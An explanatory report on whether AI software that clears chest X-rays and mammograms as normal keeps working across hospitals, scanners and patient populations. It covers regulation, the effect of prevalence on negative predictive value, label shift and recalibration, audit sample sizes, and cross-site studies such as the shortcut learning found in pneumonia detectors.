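# Does a learned notion of "normal" transfer across populations and deployment sites?

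## What it means for software to clear a scan as normal

Radiology departments produce images faster than radiologists can read them. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), chest X-rays alone account for around 40% of diagnostic imaging, and the UK has a 30% shortfall of radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. Many of those images show nothing wrong. Several companies therefore sell, or hope to sell, normal-clearing classifiers, which mark some scans as normal so that no person needs to read them and pass the rest to radiologists.

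Software that clears normal scans is even more attractive in breast screening, where European programmes read every mammogram twice. Vara, a Berlin company, estimates that about 97% of the images are normal. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's product. Tuberculosis programmes use closely related software to score chest X-rays and decide who gets a sputum test.

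Developers train such software on images from some places and then offer it to hospitals elsewhere, where the patients, the machines and the radiologists' habits may differ. If the learned notion of "normal" does not transfer, the errors are hard to notice because nobody looks at the scans where they occur.

### From image to report

A doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough. The software gives the image an abnormality score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning the scan is more likely abnormal. It then compares the score with a threshold set in advance, say 10. If the scan scores 14, it goes into the radiologist's queue as usual. If it scores 6, the software clears it, which means the doctor receives a report of a normal chest and no radiologist opens the image. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the doctor could still ask for a radiologist's review,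 but would need a reason to doubt the report.

Most radiology software marks suspicious regions or ranks the reading queue, and a radiologist still reads every image and can catch what the software missed. When software clears a scan as normal, a radiologist no longer has that chance.

Suppose the software processes 1,000 scans, and a panel of radiologists has separately determined which are abnormal. The panel's verdict is the reference standard, the judgement or test that a study treats as the truth. The numbers below are invented.

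| | Truly abnormal | Truly normal | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the software | 4 | 300 | 304 |
| Passed on to a radiologist | 396 | 300 | 696 |
| All scans | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of scans that are truly abnormal: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the software does not clear: 396 of 400, or 99%.
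- Specificity is the share of normal scans that it does clear: 300 of 600, or 50%.
- The clearance rate is the share of all scans that it clears: 304 of 1,000, or about 30%. This is roughly the work it saves.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared scans that are truly normal: 300 of 304, or 98.7%.

The four abnormal scans in the top row are the dangerous errors. Sensitivity falls as their share of all abnormal scans rises, and NPV falls as their share of all cleared scans rises. A patient with a normal report cares about the NPV. But the NPV and the clearance rate combine counts from both columns, so they depend on the proportion of the hospital's scanned patients who are ill, unlike sensitivity and specificity, which each use a single column. None of the measures accounts for how serious an error is, so a missed old rib fracture counts the same as a missed tumour.

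The proportions in the table are fairly realistic. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous use reached sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities between 28% and 67%. The threshold sets this trade-off. Raising it moves scans from the second row into the first, which saves more work but misses more disease; lowering it does the reverse. A hospital that picks a different threshold from the one used in a study will therefore get a different sensitivity.

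Another measure, the AUC, doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on how the software ranks the scans. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 means that every abnormal scan scores higher than every normal one.

(The literature is not consistent in its vocabulary. Some researchers treat "normal" as the thing to find, and what they call sensitivity is then the specificity of the list above.)

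### Two ways to build "normal"

The walk-through did not explain where the abnormality score comes from. Developers can produce it in two quite different ways, and the choice affects what a low score means.

One way to clear a scan is to train a model on a normal class. Radiologists label a large collection of scans as normal or abnormal, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. A variant trains only on normal scans and scores a new scan by how much it differs from them. Either way, "normal" means that a scan resembles those that radiologists called normal. Those scans reflect particular patients, machines and labelling habits. A scan showing a disease that was absent from the training collection may get any score.

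The alternative is to build detectors for a list of named findings and to call normal whatever none of them picks up. "Normal" is then a residual class. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, built one out of Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a commercial product whose maker designed it to find abnormalities. For each radiograph it gives ten scores from 0 to 100: for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), consolidation, fibrosis, calcification, nodules, an enlarged heart, a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), fluid around the lung, air around the lung, and free air in the abdomen. The researchers turned the detector round by defining

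normality = 100 − the highest of the ten scores

and counted a radiograph as normal when its normality exceeded a chosen value. If the nodule score is 8 and the other nine are lower, the normality is 92. Only the highest score matters, so a scan with a single score of 30 and a scan with ten scores of 30 come out as equally normal. It also means that one detector which reacts badly to a new X-ray machine is enough to stop healthy scans from clearing, however well the other nine behave.

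When "normal" is a residual class, it can include any abnormality that has no detector. The panel of three chest radiologists in the same study worked from a longer list of findings, including rib fractures, hiatus hernia and air under the skin, which the software does not score. The software may still flag such a scan by chance, if something else in the image sets off one of its ten detectors. It also doesn't use the side view or the patient's earlier X-rays, so it cannot detect a change that shows only by comparison. Schalekamp and colleagues report a case where a missing detector probably mattered. One of the scans that the turned-round detector wrongly cleared had a CT-confirmed mass at the left hilum, where the airways and vessels enter the lung. The software detects widening only in the upper part of the mediastinum, which the researchers suggest may explain the miss.

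ChestEye, an earlier product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, detects 75 findings, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. A scan in which it detects none of these is safer to call normal than one checked for only ten, but it could still show an abnormality that isn't on the list.

A buyer often cannot tell from a product's output which of the two ways it was built. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ChestLink, Oxipit's normal-clearing classifier, sorts X-rays into "high-confidence normal" and the rest. A product built either way could use that label. Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose the criteria for "normal" that they used in development and testing. This is reasonable because a hospital needs to know whether the diseases common among its patients were in the training examples or on the list of detectors.

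### What differs between sites, and what might fail to transfer

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Four kinds of shift between hospitals matter most here.

Patient populations differ between sites in age, chronic illness and ethnicity, and so does the case mix, meaning which diseases, at which severity, make up the abnormal scans. Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. The prevalence of abnormal scans also differs widely. In the two Dutch hospitals that Schalekamp and colleagues examined, 29% of the radiographs were normal, compared with 46% to 48% in an earlier primary care study they cite. Sites also use different X-ray machines and different processing to turn the raw signal into a picture. Their protocols differ in which patients get a scan, whether patients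 stand or lie in bed, which views the radiographer takes, and what the local radiologists think worth reporting.

The same shifts occur within a single hospital over time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists changes in the local population, new imaging equipment and software updates among the reasons a tool's performance may change after installation.

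Asking whether "normal" transfers across such differences runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

The ranking of scans transfers if abnormal scans at the new site still score higher than normal ones, which the AUC measures. If the ranking fails, no threshold will make the software work there, and the site needs to have it trained further or use another product.

A threshold may not transfer to a new machine. If the machine adds 5 points to every score, the order of the scans stays the same, and so does the AUC. But with the threshold still at 10, a healthy scan that used to score 6 now scores 11 and goes to a radiologist, so the clearance rate drops. If the machine instead subtracts 5 points, an abnormal scan that used to score 14 now scores 9, and the software clears it. A good AUC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe there at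 its original threshold. The hospital can fix this kind of failure by gathering its own scans and using them to choose a new threshold.

The difficulty in transferring the meaning of "normal" may come more from people than from software. Nash and colleagues find no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. One study they quote calls an image normal only if it has no abnormal findings, counting chronic changes and anatomical variants as abnormal, and calls images with minor findings "unremarkable". The images of a healthy young adult and of an elderly patient with long-standing lung disease may both be normal for that person. After an operation, the radiologist has to separate the expected changes from the urgent ones.

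The definition of "normal" greatly affects the results. Schalekamp and colleagues sorted 1,670 radiographs and found 479 with no abnormality and another 332 with only clinically irrelevant findings, such as medical devices or the wires that hold a breastbone together after surgery. The share of normal radiographs is therefore 29% if normal means no findings at all, and 49% if it allows clinically irrelevant ones. The NPV of the turned-round detector was 81% when every finding counted as an error and 98% when only urgent and critical findings did.

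Software that reproduces one hospital's definition perfectly will thus look faulty in a hospital with a stricter one, and recalibration helps only after the second hospital has decided what it wants cleared. Oxipit itself names disagreement between radiologists among the considerations behind limiting ChestLink to reports on healthy patients, in Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*

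### Where autonomous clearing is allowed

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets the relevant law. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* announced that ChestLink had received the mark, in March 2022 according to AuntMinnie. The mark allows the software to report on chest X-rays that show no abnormalities without involving a radiologist. ChestLink is in risk class IIb, one step above the Lunit detector's class IIa, and Oxipit says the certificate opens 32 European markets.

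Breast screening followed in September 2026, when Vara announced a class IIb mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms on its own. Constantin explains that the mark covers only organised population screening, not women with symptoms, and that at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the software does not clear. Constantin also points out that Vara's headline study tested a different mode of the software.

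British law blocked both uses as of April 2026. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, require a named referrer, practitioner and operator for every imaging study, and Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal because a human operator must be the final signatory. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, guidance for developers in England, likewise states that only trained people can be responsible for the clinical evaluation, and that AI may support their decision but not replace it. Oxipit (2025) suggests that ChestLink could be used in Britain if a radiologist signs the automatically generated report, but this would put a person back in the process.

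The regulations have a medical rationale as well as a formal one. As they use the term, a report evaluates the patient's situation, and a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. Nash and colleagues add that data-protection law would require hospitals to let patients opt out, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for an error.

British policy has changed since then, though apparently not on this point. On 10 September 2026 a national commission on healthcare AI recommended staged authorisation, in which a new product first works under close supervision, followed by continuous monitoring, according to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Part of the commission's reasoning was that AI products may "perform differently in different settings", as quoted in HTN's *National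 Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations by 6 October. But the press release contains no proposal to amend the radiation rules, and the second edition of the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R Implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging* is based on the 2017 regulations as amended in 2024.

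Three recent decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concern other kinds of product. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a tool that detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary report text. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that a second drafting tool received the same status in November. A breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. None of the three decisions authorises software to clear a scan without a reader, and they do not establish whether any other product has that permission.

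## What arithmetic predicts when the patients change

A hospital considering buying a normal-clearing classifier usually has to take its sensitivity and specificity from a study done elsewhere, but knows roughly what share of its own scans are abnormal. If the sensitivity and specificity are the same at the hospital as in the study, these three numbers determine both the clearance rate and the NPV.

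### One classifier, three hospitals

Let π stand for the prevalence, Se for the sensitivity and Sp for the specificity. A share π of the scans is abnormal, and the software wrongly clears a fraction 1 − Se of them. The other 1 − π are normal, and the software clears a fraction Sp of those. Adding the two groups gives

clearance rate = Sp(1 − π) + (1 − Se)π

and dividing the normal group by that sum gives

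NPV = Sp(1 − π) / [Sp(1 − π) + (1 − Se)π].

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 40%, and three hospitals each run 10,000 scans through it. (The figures are invented.)

| Prevalence | Abnormal scans | Abnormal scans cleared | Normal scans cleared | All scans cleared | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 3,800 | 3,810 | 99.7% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 60 | 2,800 | 2,860 | 97.9% |
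| 60% | 6,000 | 120 | 1,600 | 1,720 | 93.0% |

The software is identical in all three rows, but one cleared scan in 14 is abnormal where prevalence is 60%, compared with one in 381 where it is 5%. The software also saves less than half as much reading at the higher prevalence. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, makes the general point that prevalence determines the absolute number of missed cases, whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity.

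The odds that a cleared scan is abnormal equal the odds before clearance multiplied by (1 − Se)/Sp. Here that factor is 0.02/0.40, or 0.05, so clearance divides the odds of an abnormality by 20 at every hospital. That is enough for a high NPV only when few scans are abnormal to begin with. To match the 99.7% NPV at 60% prevalence without clearing fewer normal scans, the software could miss only about 4 of the 6,000 abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 99.93%.

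A high NPV at a site with few abnormal scans is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is good. At 5% prevalence, a hospital that cleared scans by tossing a coin would have an NPV of 95%. In breast screening, the coin's NPV would be about 97% if Vara is right that about 97% of images are normal. A classifier much worse than the good one, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 40%, would match the good one's 99.7% NPV at 5% prevalence if it were used where only 0.5% of scans are abnormal. Out of 10,000 scans, it would miss 10 abnormal ones and clear 3,980 normal ones.

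### When sensitivity and specificity move too

The calculation so far follows the usual advice and assumes that sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of the software. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, recommends regarding them as inherently stable and sets the exceptions aside as an advanced topic.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) describes one situation in which the advice is sound. If a new hospital has a higher proportion of abnormal scans, but its normal and abnormal scans each look like those at the old hospital, both measures and the AUC stay the same. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, gets worse. This theoretical result has had little testing on real diagnostic models. Only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies that van Amsterdam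 used as an empirical check concerned diagnosis.

Machine learning researchers distinguish several ways two sites can differ. Let x be the image and y its true status, normal or abnormal.

- Under **label shift**, the proportion of abnormal cases p(y) changes, but the appearance of each group, p(x|y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. More people have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same as before.
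- Under **covariate shift**, the mix of images p(x) changes, but the chance that a given image is abnormal, p(y|x), does not. A hospital with older patients sees more curved spines and enlarged hearts, and each such image means what it meant elsewhere.
- Under **concept shift**, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same image gets a different label. One hospital counts a healed rib fracture as abnormal and another does not.

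Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the last of these "annotation shift" when it comes from labelling rules or the labellers' experience. They see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

It is hard to say which kind of shift a new scanner causes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, along with protocols and patient populations, as causes of covariate shift. But if the new machine makes every lung slightly whiter, an image that used to indicate early fluid may now show a healthy chest, in which case p(y|x) has changed after all. Castro and colleagues avoid the problem with a separate category, acquisition shift, in which the same anatomy produces a different image.

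A change in case mix can also make the software less reliable, even when the prevalence stays the same. Suppose that at the hospital with 30% prevalence, 2,400 of the 3,000 abnormal scans show obvious disease and 600 show subtle disease. If the software misses 0.5% of the obvious cases and 8% of the subtle ones, it misses 12 and 48 respectively, or 60 in all, which gives the 98% sensitivity assumed above. Now suppose another hospital has the same prevalence and the same number of abnormal scans, but 1,800 of them are subtle. The software misses 6 obvious and 144 subtle cases. Its sensitivity drops to 95% and its NPV drops from 97.9% to 94.9%, although it misses the same percentage of each kind of case as before.

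Medical statisticians call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to the fact that most diseases are a matter of degree, so errors concentrate among people near the line between ill and healthy. They simulated two populations in which 20% of people were ill. When many people were near the line, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the ill and the healthy formed well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. A study that recruits its ill patients from a hospital clinic and its healthy ones from elsewhere will tend to produce well-separated groups, which make the test look more accurate. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a meta-analysis in which MRI for ruptured breast implants looked far more accurate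 in studies of patients with symptoms.

According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rarer. When a classifier that clears normal cases moves from a hospital to a screening clinic, the lower prevalence raises its NPV, while the milder disease lowers it. If sensitivity drops from 98% to 90% at 5% prevalence, the classifier misses 50 people in every 10,000 screened instead of 10. The NPV is still 98.7%, so the clinic might not notice the extra missed cases.

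It is less clear how regular this is. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found that prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity had no consistent direction. In larger collections of studies, sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence, which is consistent with the simulation. Prevalence is only a rough proxy for severity, and a hospital cannot use it to calculate a test's sensitivity in its own patients.

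### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

Under pure label shift, there is a good repair. Some classifiers give their score as a probability, and a hospital might decide to clear any scan with less than a 2% chance of being abnormal. Such probabilities depend on the prevalence in the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the software's probability, π the training prevalence and π′ the prevalence at the new site, then

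corrected p = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

Suppose the training prevalence was 30% and the software estimates a 2% chance that a scan is abnormal. At a hospital with 60% prevalence, the corrected figure is 6.7%, and the scan should go to a radiologist. At 5% prevalence, it is 0.25%. The correction doesn't change the order of the scans, so the AUC stays the same. A hospital needs the correction if it chose its threshold to give a certain risk per cleared patient, but not if it chose the threshold to give a certain sensitivity, which label shift does not affect.

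A hospital that does not know its prevalence can estimate it from the software's output. Lipton and colleagues do this by comparing how often the software gives each answer at the new site with how often it gave that answer for each true class at the old one. For a normal-clearing classifier, this amounts to solving the clearance-rate formula for π:

π = (Sp − clearance rate) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If the invented classifier clears 17.2% of scans, the estimated prevalence is (0.40 − 0.172)/0.38, or 60%, and no radiologist needs to label any scans. Because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in the clearance rate becomes an error of 2.6 points in the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate if three conditions hold: p(x|y) is the same at both sites, the training data contain every class that occurs at the new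 site, and the classifier's answers distinguish between the classes (here, Se + Sp − 1 is not zero).

Saerens and colleagues instead start from the training prevalence, correct every probability, take the average as the new prevalence, and repeat until it settles. They trained networks on equal numbers of each class from three small medical datasets (diabetes, breast cancer and liver disorders), then applied them where the true prevalence was 20%. The method estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. Accuracy on the diabetes data rose from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% achievable with the true prevalence. But the method needs initial probabilities that are roughly right, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that it can do harm when the calibration step does not correct for systematic bias.

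Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks for 30 medical tasks on balanced data and then made one class up to ten times as common as another. Calibration got steadily worse, and decision thresholds tuned on the original data were no longer the best ones. Recalibration weighted by the new prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero and cut the expected loss from wrong decisions by 25% on average. But they changed the prevalence by resampling, so p(x|y) stayed the same by construction, which isn't guaranteed in real hospitals.

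The assumption can fail without any visible sign. Suppose prevalence stays at 30%, but a new scanner raises the scores of healthy chests and specificity falls from 40% to 25%. The clearance rate drops to 18.1%, and the formula above then gives a prevalence of 58%. A hospital that trusted this estimate would correct for a rise in prevalence that had not happened. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn of this confusion in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* and propose a way to detect it. They resample the old data to match the estimated prevalence and check whether the images at the two sites still differ. If they do, something besides prevalence has changed.

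A changed case mix also breaks the assumption. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* models each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses whose proportions can vary, which is closer to what happens when subtle disease replaces obvious disease.

Whether label shift is a reasonable assumption also depends on the reference standard. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image would change the label. It would not change a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the image, but it might change a radiologist's verdict, which is based on the image. Label shift is therefore a natural assumption for biopsy labels and much less justified for radiologists' labels. Many studies of normal-clearing classifiers, including the Dutch one by Schalekamp and colleagues, use a panel of radiologists as the reference standard.

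### Offset and overlap

A new threshold can correct for a machine that shifts every score by the same amount, but not for abnormal scans whose scores have moved closer to those of normal scans. In the sketch below, each column shows where 100 scans fall. At the original site, a threshold of 15 clears 40 of the 100 normal scans and 2 of the 100 abnormal ones, as before.

| Score | Original site: normal | Original site: abnormal | Offset: normal | Offset: abnormal | Overlap: normal | Overlap: abnormal |
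|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–10 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 10–15 | 25 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 15–20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 25 | 9 |
| 20–25 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Over 25 | 15 | 80 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 70 |

At the site with the offset, every score is 5 points lower. The old threshold clears 65 normal scans and 7 abnormal ones, so sensitivity falls to 93%. Moving the threshold to 10 restores the original figures exactly.

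At the site with more overlap, the normal scans score as they did originally, but more of the abnormal ones have low scores, perhaps because the disease is subtler. The old threshold clears 8 of 100 abnormal scans. Moving it to 10 brings the sensitivity back to 98%, but the software then clears only 15 of 100 normal scans instead of 40. No threshold can both keep the sensitivity at 98% and clear 40% of normal scans, because the two groups' scores overlap more than they did originally.

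Real machines do produce offsets. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a mammography scanner that was new to the software. The AUC held up but the old threshold failed, and realigning the scores raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one from 0.295 to 0.651. The method needs no labels and stretches the new site's scores until their distribution matches the old one. It therefore attributes the whole difference to the machine, the opposite of what the prevalence correction assumes. At a hospital where prevalence really had risen from 30% to 60%, matching the scores would push the clearance rate back up to 28.6%, when the software ought to clear 17.2%.

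Overlap is also harder to notice than an offset. At 30% prevalence, the offset in the table raises the clearance rate from 28.6% to 47.6%, which any hospital would see. The overlap raises it only to 30.4%, but increases missed abnormal scans from 60 to 240 per 10,000. Monitoring the clearance rate, or the scores in general, therefore cannot replace looking at cleared scans.

### How many clean audits are enough

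Suppose a hospital's radiologists read a random sample of n cleared scans and find nothing wrong. The miss rate r, here the share of cleared scans that are abnormal (1 − NPV), may still be above zero. The chance that all n scans are normal is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

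If a hospital audits 100 cleared scans and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be 3%. To support a claim of "below 0.1%", the hospital needs about 3,000 audits without a miss, and at a clearance rate of 28.6% it has to process about 10,500 scans to get them. If it finds one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of audited scans, so it needs about 4,700 audits. The invented classifier would almost certainly fail this test even at 5% prevalence, where its true miss rate is 0.26%. It could meet the claim only where fewer than about 2% of scans are abnormal.

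The bound assumes that the radiologists doing the audit recognise every abnormality. If they overlook the same faint nodules as the software, the audit still finds no misses. The bound is also a worst case, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper limits in later decisions out of caution can lead to bad decisions, and recommend explicitly combining the data with what is already known. A hospital could do this with results from other sites, provided it has good reason to think they are similar.

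Clean audits at one hospital can support a much weaker claim when the software moves to another. Suppose a hospital with 5% prevalence has completed its 3,000 audits and can claim a miss rate below 0.1%. This implies that (1 − Se)/Sp is at most about 0.019, where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. If both stay the same at a hospital with 60% prevalence, the same audits support only a miss rate below 2.8%. If the case mix also differs, the audits no longer support the 2.8% limit.

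## Experiments that isolate one change: hospital, machine or disease

Arithmetic can show what follows if a classifier's sensitivity falls or its scores shift at a new site, but not whether either happens. To find out, researchers keep a trained model fixed, try to change only one thing about its input images, and measure its results again. They rarely isolate that change perfectly. Moving to a new hospital changes the patients, machines and labelling habits together, while a software upgrade on an X-ray machine changes little else.

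Many of these experiments use models that detect named diseases and do not clear normal scans. They are relevant here because a residual-class "normal", meaning that no disease was detected, is only as reliable as the disease detectors.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network works outside the hospital that supplied its training images. To their knowledge, nobody had done this in radiology before. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images alone, on Mount Sinai images alone and on both together.

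The network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. Neither was significantly worse on images from Indiana than on those from its own site, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could have detected only a large drop.

For software that clears scans, the loss is bigger than these AUCs suggest. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia. At those thresholds, the Mount Sinai network would have cleared 43% of the pneumonia-free images at Mount Sinai, but only 17.5% at the NIH and 9% in Indiana. (The Indiana figure depends on the scores of one or two pneumonia images.) The drop reflects greater overlap between the scores of images with and without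 pneumonia. A uniform shift in scores would not explain it, because each site had its own threshold.

Training on both hospitals made the network no better at telling ill from healthy patients within either one. Its AUC was 0.805 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on new NIH images, about the same as for the networks trained at each hospital separately. Its AUC on the two sets combined was much higher, at 0.931, because that figure also reflects comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

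### Why the shortcut pays in training

Here the hospital was the shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

Training adjusts a network to bring its predicted probabilities closer to the labels. Before the network has learned any signs in the lungs, its best prediction for every image is the overall rate of pneumonia. Any feature that reveals the hospital allows a much better prediction, 34% for images from Mount Sinai and 1% for the others. The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high in the Mount Sinai group, and few signs in the lungs are that informative.

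The hospital is also easy to recognise. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right, but it did not need them. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source. If a network can recognise the hospital this easily, its scores will reflect the hospital's disease prevalence.

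This is valid on the pooled data, because the correct probability for an image does depend on the prevalence at its hospital. But at a third hospital, the score depends on which of the first two hospitals its images resemble, which is unrelated to how many of its own patients are ill.

To check that prevalence was the cause, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

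| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia prevalence was equal across the hospitals, the network performed as well in Indiana as in internal testing. As the difference in prevalence grew, performance rose in internal testing and fell in Indiana. The internal rise is well established. The Indiana figures are less certain because, with 39 pneumonia cases, each could be off by about 0.09.

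The network trained on both hospitals' full data had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network (0.725 and 0.756), so these results don't show that pooling hospitals does harm. Its AUC fell from 0.931 mostly because the 0.931 was inflated. Some of the difference between hospitals also came from the labels, since Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

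Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

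Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that treats it. A network that relies on the tube may do well wherever doctors use tubes but miss the untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department, which is about the worst error that software for clearing normal X-rays can make.

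*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) later described a partial remedy, which is to train a network so that its output carries no information about the direction of the X-ray beam. That direction tends to differ between bedridden patients and those who can stand. The network did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. But the method requires developers to identify the shortcut in advance, which nobody at Mount Sinai had done for reversed colours.

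### "No finding" at four institutions, with radiologists for comparison

In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) looked beyond pneumonia alone and came closer to testing whether a model can clear an X-ray as normal. They trained one type of network separately on four large public collections of chest X-rays: ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. The AUCs for "no finding", one of the labels the collections share, were as follows.

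| Tested on | Trained on ChestX-ray14 | Trained on CheXpert | Trained on MIMIC-CXR | Trained on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PadChest | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

In every row, the network trained on the same collection did best. The best network trained on another collection was 0.02 to 0.04 behind, and the worst was up to 0.12 behind. But the network trained on ChestX-ray14 did better on two other collections than on its own, which is odd if what matters is how much the test collection differs from the training collection. The labels are a likely reason. Software had extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, and Pooch and colleagues cite an inspection that found the ChestX-ray14 labels much less accurate than their makers had estimated. Networks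 trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, whose labels came from the same extraction software, did well on each other's collections. Some apparent failures to recognise normal scans may therefore reflect differences in how the collections label scans as normal.

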